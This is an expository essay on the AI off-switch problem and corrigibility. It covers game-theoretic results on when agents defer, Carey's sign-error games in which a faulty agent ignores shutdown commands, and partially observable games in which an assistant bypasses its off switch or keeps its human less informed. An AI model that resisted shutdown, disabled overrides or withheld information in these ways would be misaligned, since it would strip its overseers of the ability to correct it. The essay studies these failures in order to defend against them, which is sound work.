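The basic game assumes that asking takes none of the human's time or attention. If it takes an amount worth $c$ to the human, the robot asks only when $\Delta$ is greater than $c$. With $c = 1$, Rob asks in the first row of the table, where asking is now worth 17 and booking without asking is worth 10. In the second row, Rob books without asking, because asking is worth 39.5 and booking is worth 40.

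People would mostly want this, since an assistant that sought approval for everything would be of little use. Acting without asking also isn't disobedience. If a rational Alice calls to stop the booking before Rob has made it, the call shows that the hotel has negative value to her, and Rob stops. Because asking is a burden, Rob asks less often and Alice has fewer chances to intervene, but when she does, Rob has as much reason to obey as before.

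The penalty for communicating matters most when the agent is certain of what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a human sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options, and the robot infers the human's utility function from them. If messages carry no penalty, a robot that is certain of the utility function loses nothing by deferring to a rational human. If they carry any penalty, it never defers, even to a rational human. Human attention is also limited, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) focuses on how to allocate it, without relying on the agent being unsure of what people want.

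The basic game also ends after one decision, so the robot loses no later opportunities by being switched off. Suppose Rob could propose a second hotel after the first, with a value between −40 and 60. Staying on and asking about it is worth 18. If Alice responds to the first proposal by telling Rob to switch off, Rob learns that the first hotel is bad but nothing about the second. Rob's best policy is then to drop the first booking and stay on, disobeying the command.

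This problem arises because Alice has only one way to refuse. If she can also say "not that one, but carry on", a rational Alice will use the off command only when nothing Rob could later propose is worth having, and Rob again does best to obey. But she then has to judge everything Rob might do in future, which is much harder than judging one hotel, so she will make more mistakes and Rob will have more reason to discount what she says.

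### Why the reason to defer fades

As the robot learns what the human values, its gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5 and then to 0.005, as the table shows. The rate of human error it can tolerate falls too. Once the robot is certain, the gain is 0, and any penalty for asking or any chance of human error is enough to make it act alone.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, argues that this could affect an agent's behaviour long before it has finished learning. Suppose an AI has three candidate goals and has begun to pursue one of them. It sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and infers that this goal is wrong, leaving two that it considers equally likely. To add some numbers, suppose the best compromise between the two scores 0.4 under either goal, while people left to themselves would score 0.7 under the right one because they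 know which it is. If those are the only options, the AI shuts down.

But the AI could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursue that goal, for a score of perhaps 0.95. If it expects to be able to do this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain. *The Off-Switch Game* also acknowledges that if the button is not the robot's only source of information, the robot may disable it, learn from other sources and then decide.

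Making the agent's remaining uncertainty impossible to resolve would not preserve deference, according to Arbital. Deference depends on the agent believing that human behaviour is informative about the goal, and an agent that believes this will also expect to learn about the goal by watching people. If no observation could settle what the goal is, the agent would average over the possible goals and act as if it had a fixed one.

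Some uncertainty may persist without any such design. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a robot that infers a person's goal from actions that suit more than one goal. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely, and an action is the single best choice under the true goal but tied for best with one other action under the alternative. If the robot sees a perfectly rational person take that action, its probability for the true goal rises only from one half to two thirds. If both goals have exactly the same best actions, the robot learns nothing from watching. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if the person's answer to a direct proposal would reveal more than their ordinary behaviour does.

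In simulations for *The Off-Switch Game*, making the robot less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update, and the loss from extra uncertainty was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

An agent defers less as it becomes more certain of the goal, but if it has learned the goal correctly, people lose nothing when it acts without waiting for them. A rational human would have approved the action anyway, and a human about to stop a good action by mistake is better off if the agent goes ahead.

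The reply is right about an agent that has learned correctly. But an agent whose prior excluded the true goal, or whose model of human behaviour was wrong, could become just as certain and see just as little to gain from deferring. People want an off switch mainly for that case. Arbital predicts, but does not prove, that any prior people know how to write down would lead a powerful AI to a goal far from what they value. Carey does construct examples in which errors in the reward function remove the reason to obey.

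### Simulations of obedience and payoff

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that learns from the orders it receives. In its model, the supervision POMDP, the only thing hidden from the robot is the reward parameter $\theta$, which the human knows. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot carries out that action or another. The reward is $\theta^{T}\phi(s,a)$, a sum of the action's features weighted by $\theta$.

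Milli and colleagues compared a blindly obedient robot, which always follows the latest order, with robots that estimate $\theta$ from all the orders so far and take the best action under that estimate. They defined obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with following every order. Their analysis treats each step as independent of the one before, so an action affects only the current reward.

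A robot can earn more reward than a blindly obedient one only by sometimes disobeying. If its model is correct, its best policy is to act on the average of $\theta$ given the orders so far. This policy never does worse in expectation than blind obedience, and the two coincide only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, if a person usually orders the right action but sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will eventually have seen enough orders to recognise the mistakes.

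In the simulations, the robot had 10 actions and 10 features. The weights and features came from standard normal distributions, with new features at every step. The human chose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, with $\beta=2$. Given two actions whose rewards differed by 2, the human would order the better one 73% of the time. A robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $\theta$ that makes the past orders most probable, was obedient at first and became less so as it learned. Eventually it followed only the optimal orders, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. When the human made more errors, the advantage grew more slowly because the orders were noisier evidence, but it ended up higher.

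How a robot estimates $\theta$ affects whether it follows its first order. Milli and colleagues proved that if some robot that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ would follow that order, the maximum likelihood robot would too, provided the limit on the size of its estimate is loose enough. A wrong value of $\beta$ also doesn't change the maximum likelihood robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimate. The policy that is optimal under a correct model has neither property.

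Later simulations by Benavoli and colleagues tested a robot that has to decide whether to wait for the human's decision, whereas Milli's robot always receives an order before it acts. In 1,000 runs, the robot received 30 noisy choices, estimated the human's utility and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. It never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, but three methods that tracked its uncertainty all led it to defer in some runs. These results are compatible with Milli's, despite seeming to point the other way, because a single best estimate can lead a robot to follow an order it already has but gives it no reason to wait for one from a human who sometimes errs.

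Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong set of features. A robot that lacked features that mattered to the human was less obedient than it should have been, and it could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model, but it still earned more than the blindly obedient robot and approached the maximum advantage.

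Geometry explains much of this difference. The robot follows an order only if some value of $\theta$ would make the ordered action the best. With a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so the robot would refuse the other 8 of the 10 possible orders, however often the human repeated them. With 10 features, some $\theta$ makes each of the 10 actions best, so the robot can obey any first order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, and propose a check for missing ones.

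None of these simulated orders was a command to shut down. When the robot wrongly refused an order, the human lost one step's reward and the next order came as usual. A robot that wrongly refuses to shut down may do irreversible damage, so the average rewards in these simulations are little guide to how much disobedience would be acceptable in that case. Later work has made such learning possible on a much larger scale. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helped people effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. This is evidence that a robot can assist people while unsure of what they want, but not that it would let them switch it off.

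## Errors in the reward function that remove the reason to obey

Carey considers a more dangerous error than the missing features that Milli and colleagues studied. In Carey's case, the reward function itself is wrong, and the agent refuses a command to shut down. The loss from that refusal can be far greater than anything the agent could ever gain.

### A value learner that may have the wrong reward function

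Carey's model is a "supervision POMDP with imperfection":

$$M=\langle S,\,S_T,\,S_B,\,\Theta,\,A,\,R_H,\,T,\,P_0\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of world states, including a starting state $s_a$.
- $S_T$ contains the terminal states, which end the game. One of them is the off state, $s_{SD}$.
- $S_B$ contains the button states, the non-terminal states in which the shutdown action is available.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout a game.
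- $A$ is the set of actions, including the shutdown action $a_{SD}$.
- $R_H(s,a,\theta)$ is the human's reward function.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state.
- $P_0$ is the joint distribution of $\theta$ and the agent's own reward function, $R_R$.

A game begins with a draw of $\theta$ and $R_R$ from $P_0$. At each step, the human sees the state and orders an action, which can be $a_{SD}$ only in a button state. The agent sees the state and the order, then takes the ordered action or any other available one. The game ends when it reaches a terminal state.

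The agent is designed to be uncertain only about $\theta$, which it learns about from the human's orders. It takes $R_R$ to be the human's reward function and doesn't represent the possibility that this is wrong, so no order can count as evidence of an error in $R_R$.

The agent also assumes that the human orders the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random, where $0 < \varepsilon < 0.01$. Distrust of human judgement therefore does not explain the agent's disobedience in the games below.

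### Two games with a sign error

The first game has no off switch. From the starting state, action $a'$ ends the game with a reward of 1. Action $a$ leads to a second state, $s_b$, where every action ends the game with a reward of $2-52\theta$. Since $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $a$ is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. The agent has the correct reward function with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, independently of $\theta$, its reward function has a sign error and gives $2+52\theta$ instead. Under that function, $a$ is worth either 2 or 54.

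An agent with the correct reward function obeys. Before any order, it values $a$ at 2 − 52 × 0.5 = −24 and prefers $a'$. If the human orders $a$, the agent's probability that $\theta=1$ drops below 0.005, which raises the value of $a$ above 1.74, so the agent takes it.

The faulty agent believes $a$ is the better action whatever $\theta$ is, so it concludes that an order to take $a'$ can only be a slip. A slip is equally likely under both values of $\theta$, so the order leaves the agent's belief at even odds. The agent values $a$ at 28 and $a'$ at 1, so it takes $a$. It estimates that it gains 27 by disobeying, but the human loses 51 if $\theta$ is 1.

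If the human always gives the best order, the game is worth

$$0.5\times 2+0.45\times 1-0.05\times 50=-1.05.$$

The first term covers games with $\theta=0$, in which both kinds of agent earn 2. The second covers working agents with $\theta=1$, and the third covers faulty agents with $\theta=1$. For each game, Carey asks whether any human policy can earn a positive expected reward. No policy can in this game, because the faulty agent ignores every order and no outcome is worth more than 2. Even if the other 95% of games all earned 2, they would contribute only 1.9, which is less than the 2.5 lost to faulty agents with $\theta=1$.

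If the sign error has probability $q$, the game's expected value is $1.5-25.5q$, which is positive when $q$ is below about 5.9%. At an error rate of 5%, a designer would do better on average by running this agent than by not running it, though one run in forty would still end in a loss of 50.

The second game adds a way to shut down. State $s_b$ becomes a button state, from which $a_{SD}$ leads to the off state with a reward of 0. A human who sees the agent arrive there with $\theta=1$ will order it to shut down. The faulty agent ignores the order because it values continuing at either 2 or 54, so continuing beats shutting down whatever it believes. A working agent obeys the command but doesn't need it, because it has already followed the order to take $a'$. Adding the shutdown option leaves the value of the game at −1.05.

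Stronger evidence would not change this agent's decision, because the command would be a mistake under every value of $\theta$ that the agent considers. It would have changed the decision of the confident agent in the earlier worked example, which ignored a command because its prior outweighed the evidence.

### An agent hard-coded to obey

Suppose that programmers hard-code the agent to take $a_{SD}$ whenever the human orders it. The agent knows this and makes all its other choices as before. Carey points out that this is equivalent to a button that overrides the agent's action.

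The human can now win by ordering $a'$ first and $a_{SD}$ second. A working agent follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty agent ignores it, goes to $s_b$ and shuts down there, for a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

That is enough to answer Carey's question, but the human can do better by using what they know about $\theta$. If $\theta=0$, they should order $a$ and let the agent finish, which earns 2 whether or not the agent is faulty. If $\theta=1$, they should order $a'$ and then shut down any agent that reaches $s_b$. This policy earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45.

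| Case | Probability | No override | Override, orders ignore $\theta$ | Override, orders depend on $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0$, correct reward function | 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $\theta=0$, sign error | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\theta=1$, correct reward function | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta=1$, sign error | 0.05 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward | | −1.05 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

The human doesn't have to know in advance whether the agent is faulty, because when $\theta=1$, an agent that reaches $s_b$ has just disobeyed an order, which reveals the fault. The override removes the whole loss of 2.5, and the result is only 0.05 below the 1.5 that an agent with no chance of error would earn.

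The faulty agent walks into the button state because it doesn't expect anyone to use the button. It believes that shutting down there is never right, so the command would come only by accident, with a probability below 1 in 300. The agent would still give up as much as 0.09 in reward to avoid that small risk, and in Carey's later games, where it can go around the button without losing reward, it does so.

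### Why the off-switch theorem doesn't help

*The Off-Switch Game* proves that a robot gains by deferring to a rational human if it thinks its action could be good or bad. The faulty agent in $s_b$ thinks carrying on is worth either 2 or 54. It sees no chance of a bad outcome, so it has nothing to gain by deferring, just like a robot that is certain of the goal. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that this agent will defer.

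Milli's guarantee, that acting on the average of $\theta$ never does worse in expectation than following orders, assumes the agent has the correct posterior. After an order to take $a'$, the correct probability of $\theta=1$ is above 0.99. The faulty agent leaves it at 0.5, even if the human repeats the order a thousand times. Milli and colleagues warned that with a wrong model the autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret".

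None of this refutes *The Off-Switch Game*, which left misspecification for later study and warned that an agent overconfident in its utility estimates would be hard to correct. The disagreement is about how much a designer should rely on a theorem whose assumptions are most likely to fail in the situations that call for an off switch.

Carey and Everitt later listed conditions under which a value learner will shut down whenever it should. These conditions are demanding even if the reward function has no bugs. The agent must learn the human's values with certainty from what it observes, and it must be able to control whether it shuts down. The human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything the human has observed, apart from the values themselves.

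### Wrong priors and weak signals

The sign error is only one example. Carey says that a trivial modification would produce the same problem with a wrong prior, and that a bad discount rate can cause related problems. The claim about priors needs qualification. If the agent in the first game has the correct reward function but starts out almost sure that $\theta=0$, an order to take $a'$ multiplies the odds of $\theta=1$ by 199, even with $\varepsilon$ as high as 0.01. The agent will ignore the order only if its prior probability for $\theta=1$ was below about 1 in 10,000. A merely bad prior therefore would not reproduce Carey's result, although a prior of exactly zero would.

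A less extreme prior can do the same damage if the human can't send a strong signal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example with a robot that helps a person stack blocks. The person wants a shape that needs the next block at the side, but the robot suspects that they want an L, which could take the next block at the side or on top. Putting the block at the side only doubles the odds of the true goal, so a robot that began with a probability above 2/3 for the L still thinks the L more likely and completes it. Putting the block on top doesn't help either, because the robot then completes the L by adding the side block. The person has no move that prevents the wrong result, even though the robot has the right reward for each goal and gives the true goal up to a one-in-three chance.

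That paper's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses their moves partly to inform it, rather than acting as if alone. In the class of games the paper analyses, the person can then convey any goal on the robot's list, whatever the robot believed at first. This strengthens the signal but doesn't add a missing goal to the list.

Allowing more possible values of $\theta$ can sometimes make the faulty agent obey. Suppose the designers also allow $\theta=-1$, with a prior probability of only 0.3%, and split the remaining probability evenly between 0 and 1. Under the faulty function, $a$ is worth −50 when $\theta=-1$, so the agent can now explain an order to take $a'$ as something other than a slip. One such order is enough to make it take $a'$. An agent with the correct function still follows its orders too, so the extra possibility does no harm in this example. The advice from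 Milli's simulations to include too many features rather than too few works for a similar reason.

An error doesn't have to be fatal if the agent's hypotheses are broad enough to allow for it. But Carey argues that this kind of safety would require a system to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Since exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable, developers will use approximations, which can also have bugs.

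### A check that fails when the agent confuses two actions

Milli and colleagues proposed a way to detect a wrong model, called policy mixing. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it also works out what it would have done using an estimate of $\theta$ based on that order alone. If its choices nearly always match the orders, it then starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this check increased the reward earned by robots whose models were missing features and didn't reduce it for the other robots.

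In a repeated version of Carey's first game, the check would catch the sign error. If $\theta=1$, the human orders $a'$ every time, and the faulty agent can't find a value of $\theta$ for which it would have done the same. Its predictions fail completely, so it continues to obey. If $\theta=0$, its predictions succeed, but its behaviour is harmless.

Carey's counterexample uses a different error. At every step the human chooses between a better action, $a^+$, and a worse one, $a^-$, after which the game returns to its initial state. The agent's world model treats the two as a single action, and whenever the agent chooses that action, it performs $a^-$. The human keeps ordering $a^+$, which looks to the agent like the action it would have chosen itself, so it concludes that its predictions are perfect. After the initial period, it performs $a^-$ at every step, and the losses grow without limit.

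If $a^+$ is the act of shutting down, the agent ignores shutdown commands forever while believing that it agrees with them. This requires the confusion to also affect what the agent does during the initial period, since otherwise the first shutdown order would switch it off. Such a bug is plausible, because an order interpreted through the agent's faulty categories may produce the wrong action even when the agent means to obey. The check would miss the error because it compares orders with predictions, and both use the same faulty categories. To find the error, the agent would have to observe the effects of its actions, and even that would fail if its model described those effects in the same confused terms.

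### A small module that people can verify

Carey concludes that obedience should depend on as little of the system as possible. People reach for a shutdown button when other assurances have failed, perhaps after the agent has already refused a suggestion. Some part of the system must still work, but that part could be a small, simple module with code that people can rigorously verify. A value learner built around such a module would have to meet three requirements:

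1. The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three should hold across a wide range of errors in the reward function, the prior and the set of actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which funded the work, made the same case for modular design in its announcement, *New paper*, arguing that a system that learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence.

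Sign errors do happen, and one case shows the value of a separate way to stop a system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The change also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model's output close to natural language, so the text remained fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories would have let any rater halt the process.

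Nobody could give the model a shutdown command in this case, so it never refused one. But the raters were already objecting through their ratings, the only means they had, and the bug caused those ratings to reinforce the behavior they objected to. A mechanism that stopped the run without relying on the reward would still have worked.

Carey and Everitt give another reason to separate obedience from values. Their algorithm maximises reward under three constraints: the agent must obey shutdown requests, the human must ask for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and shutting down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. The last two constraints depend on what the human actually values. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that needs the human's true utility function is not a satisfactory solution, since corrigibility is supposed to protect against errors in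 that function. The first constraint requires only specifying what it means to shut down. A verified module could therefore secure obedience without information about anyone's values, though people would still have to notice when to ask for shutdown.

### Does value learning fail more easily than other methods?

Defenders of value learning can reply that any method fails if somebody builds it wrongly. Even a verified module can have a bug, and a shutdown button that doesn't work is no better than an agent that ignores it. They can also treat choosing a good prior as a separate problem that designers have to solve whatever they think about deference.

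It matters, however, whether the two failures occur together. Suppose the override in Carey's game is as unreliable as the reward function and fails to respond one time in ten, independently of the sign error. The loss of 50 then occurs in 0.5% of games rather than 5%, and the game is worth 1.45 − 0.25 = 1.20. Even if the override failed half the time, the game would be worth 0.20. The override module doesn't need to be very reliable to be useful, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason as the reward function.

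A value learner uses its reward function both to decide what to do and to decide whether a command to stop makes sense, so a single error can corrupt both decisions. In Carey's second game, the agents that need a shutdown command never obey it. In this respect, value learning fails more easily than a separate override, at least when the error makes the agent treat the true reward function as impossible.

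The module's advantage is smaller if the agent can interfere with it. The hard-coded agent in the games above meets only the first of the three requirements. The other two concern the agent's incentives, which depend on the reward function, and that function may be wrong. Verifying the module's code would show that it responds correctly to a command, but not that the agent will leave the module alone. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a system meeting all three requirements within the CIRL framework, but did not describe one.

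## An assistant with the right goal and private information

In Carey's games, the agent refuses to shut down because its reward function is wrong. An assistant with the right reward function can also have a reason to bypass its off switch, even if the human it serves is perfectly rational. This can happen when each of them knows something the other doesn't.

Garber and colleagues study this in the partially observable off-switch game. It keeps the three options of the original off-switch game but drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. A game specifies a set of states, a prior over them, what each player observes in each state, and a payoff that both players receive. It runs as follows:

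1. Chance picks a state $S$, and the human and the assistant each receive a private observation.
2. The assistant takes the action without asking, switches itself off, or waits.
3. If the assistant waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.
4. Both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action went ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it didn't.

The human's preferences can be part of the state, so the game covers hidden goals as well as hidden facts. Both players know the rules and the prior. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the one with the highest expected payoff. They count acting without asking as disabling the off switch, because it leaves the human no chance to use it.

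### The File Deletion Game

In the main example, a human wants help deleting some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the human knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

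| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human follows the same rule as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair.

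The human can't see the code, so the best rule available to them is to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. This rule is right for modern code but wrong on both versions for legacy code, which works on 1.0 and fails on 2.0. With legacy code, waiting is worth −0.5 to both players and running the code is worth 1.

We can add a step to the game in which the human announces a decision by the same rule and the assistant chooses whether to obey. A command to stop reveals that the human has version 1.0. If the assistant has legacy code, it then knows that running the code is worth 3, so it runs it anyway. Permission to go ahead reveals that the human has version 2.0, where running legacy code is worth −1, so an assistant with legacy code doesn't run it. An assistant with modern code does as the human says. The average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest that any arrangement could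 achieve.

In the earlier worked example, the confident agent ignored a command because the command wasn't strong enough evidence that something had gone wrong. In this example, the command is perfectly reliable evidence, and that evidence favours continuing.

The assistant can earn the same 2 without overruling the human if it can tell them which code it has. It then always waits, and the human makes the right decision in all four cases.

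| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant never waits | 0.5 |
| The assistant always waits | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| The assistant reports the code type and always waits | 2 |

### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state once the human's observation is known, or $O^A \perp S \mid O^H$. Likewise, the human's observation is redundant if $O^H \perp S \mid O^A$. Their Proposition 4.3 says that some optimal policy pair has the assistant always wait if the assistant's observation is redundant, and some optimal pair has it never wait if the human's is. This is because nothing is lost when a player with a redundant observation leaves the decision to the other player.

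The proposition explains the original theorem, since the robot in the off-switch game knows nothing that the human doesn't. It also extends the theorem to humans who lack important facts, as long as the assistant lacks them too.

If the assistant has at least as many messages as it has possible observations, it can report exactly what it saw and leave the decision to the human. If the human has enough messages to do the same, the assistant can decide alone. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant can therefore get a payoff of 2 by always deferring if it reports its observation, or by never deferring if the human reports theirs.

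Informing the human or withholding information from the assistant can make the assistant defer less, though a designer might expect either step to make it defer more.

### Informing the human can reduce deference

In a variant of the game, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the assistant has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Human's version | Code A | Code B |
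|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so the human refuses. If it is 2, the human agrees. The assistant does best by waiting with either type of code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can now see the full number, the best rule is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. This rule is ideal for code B, so the assistant waits when it has B. For code A, the rule blocks a gain of 1 and permits a loss of 2, so waiting has an expected payoff of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for running the code. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking, and the overall expected payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

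With the human's extra knowledge, the two players can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5. No policy pair could do this without that knowledge, and it requires the assistant to bypass the switch. If the assistant had to wait every time, the better-informed human would still earn 7/6, so a rule against bypassing lowers the payoff by 1/6 in this game. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, it would always wait and the payoff would be 5/3.

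In another example from Garber and colleagues, giving the assistant less information makes it wait less often. The assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program, but may introduce new ones. For a novice programmer this is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert it is worth −4, −1 or 2. An assistant that can tell the three levels apart waits unless there are many bugs, when its help benefits both kinds of programmer. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it must either go ahead in both cases or wait in both. Going ahead is worth slightly more, so it now waits only when there are few bugs. The expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

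Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair, but it can increase or decrease deference. New information changes which sets of cases the two players can jointly single out for action, and the best of the newly available sets may require more waiting or less.

### Waiting as a message

A human who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the assistant's decision to wait. In the File Deletion Game, the human learns from this that the code is modern, but would make the same decisions without knowing it.

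In another of the paper's examples, the assistant's decision to wait can convey what it has seen. The human and the assistant each privately see a different number, and each number is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing from it and always lets it act, so the expected payoff is 0.5. The best policy is for the assistant to act when it sees a 1 and wait when it sees a 2. When it waits, the human can infer that it saw a 2 and lets it act only if the human's own number is 1, which raises the expected payoff to 0.75. The assistant has to bypass the switch some of the time because waiting would otherwise carry no information.

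The problem disappears if the assistant can send a different message for everything it might have seen, but adding only a few messages can make it worse. The original proof that extra messages can hurt contains a slip, because the policy it presents as best only ties with always waiting. The version below fixes this by raising one payoff. The assistant sees a letter, the human sees a number, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

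| Human sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

With no way to communicate, the assistant always waits and the human agrees only on 4, for an average payoff of 5. With two messages, the assistant does best by using one for X and the other for Y and acting without asking on Z, for an average of 6.58. If it also waited on Z, one message would have to cover two letters. A human who heard "Y or Z" would agree on 2 and 4, which is worth 18 in total when the letter is Z, while acting without asking is worth 19. With three messages, the assistant again always waits, and the average is 6.92. Garber and colleagues can make waiting as rare as they like in the two-message case by varying the probabilities and payoffs.

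They also show an example where giving the human fewer messages makes the assistant wait less. In every case where it no longer waits, the assistant switches itself off. An assistant can wait less by acting without permission or by switching itself off without asking, and only the first is a way of avoiding shutdown.

### A human who ignores what waiting reveals

People may not reason this far. Garber and colleagues therefore consider a human who looks only at their own observation and infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait. In experiments they cite, people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps about each other. They also prove that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large games. This simpler human's policy is easy to compute.

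The three-version example and the bug-fixing example come out exactly as before, so the loss of deference in them doesn't depend on waiting being a message. But more information for the human can now lower the payoff. Suppose an action is worth the following, with all six cases equally likely:

| Human sees | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

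A human who sees the exact number agrees only on 1, because the average on 2 is −0.5. The assistant always waits, and the payoff is 1/3. A human who can tell only whether the number is 3 agrees on both 1 and 2, because the average across them is +0.25. The assistant then waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, which raises the payoff to 1/2. The assistant would therefore have a reason to keep the human less informed, and Garber and colleagues compare this to known examples of assistants that tamper with people's sensors.

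### Is bypassing the switch a failure?

In the File Deletion Game, the human gains 0.75 on average because the assistant doesn't always ask. A human who understood the game would choose this arrangement, and could instruct the assistant to run legacy code and ask about modern code. An assistant that followed this instruction would be using authority the human gave it. On this view, the result is harmless, and calling it shutdown avoidance makes ordinary delegation sound sinister.

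The harmless reading is harder to defend if the human also has a button that can stop the code while it runs. A human who pressed the button on version 1.0 would stop legacy code in the one case where that code works. So the assistant gains 1.5 by disabling the button when it has legacy code, and most people who say "run legacy code" would not mean to authorise that.

The argument also depends on the human and the assistant really sharing the same payoff. Garber and colleagues note that $u$ may be the function closest to what the human tries to maximise and still leave out some of what the human cares about. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 also destroys the human's backups, so that its true payoff is −21, but the assistant's table still lists −1. An assistant that always waited would earn 0, because the human would refuse on both versions. An assistant that ran legacy code without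 asking would earn (3 − 21 + 5)/4 = −3.25, although it would calculate its payoff as 1.75.

Bypassing the switch thus gains 0.75 if the table is right and loses 3.25 if it is wrong in this way. Bypassing raises the average payoff only if the probability of the error is below about 19%. If the true payoff were −1,000, that threshold would fall to about one in 330. The human can't tell whether the table is right by watching the assistant, since it behaves identically in both cases.

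An assistant that reports the code type and waits earns 2 whether or not its table is wrong, because the human applies the true payoffs. So the case for letting an assistant bypass the switch is strong only when it can't explain what it knows, either because there is no time or because the human wouldn't understand. A very capable system may usually be in that situation, which is also where an error in its goal would do the most damage. The danger therefore seems to me to matter more wherever the possible losses are large.

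### What the model leaves out

Like the original off-switch game, this one assumes a single round, a rational human and no penalty for getting feedback. Relaxing any of these assumptions can give the assistant less reason to defer. The results describe optimal pairs of policies, which real agents may fail to find. Most of the results show only that a game with a given property exists, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether such games are common in practice. Nayebi has since extended the game to many steps.

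### Asking or acting over many steps

*The Oversight Game* drops the private information and adds time and the effort of human attention. At every step, an agent with a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. A control layer then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can substitute another action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The paper excludes forced stops to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

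The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in some state. If the switch benefits the agent, it can't harm the human. This rests on two assumptions:

- The game is a Markov potential game: when either player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as a single function shared by both.
- The part of the human's value outside that shared function doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking.

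Both hold automatically if the players have the same reward, but then the theorem shows only that whatever benefits one benefits the other. If each player's reward also has a private part of up to $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose as much as $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. One of the paper's simulations uses $\kappa = 0.5$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the human can lose up to 200, four times the penalty for a safety violation, so the guarantee is very weak.

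The paper's shared reward includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies is completely safe, then the safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty is stable, meaning that neither player can lower that penalty alone without giving up safety. The designer must be able to specify which actions are unsafe in every state, and an error in that list would have much the same effect as the errors in Carey's games.

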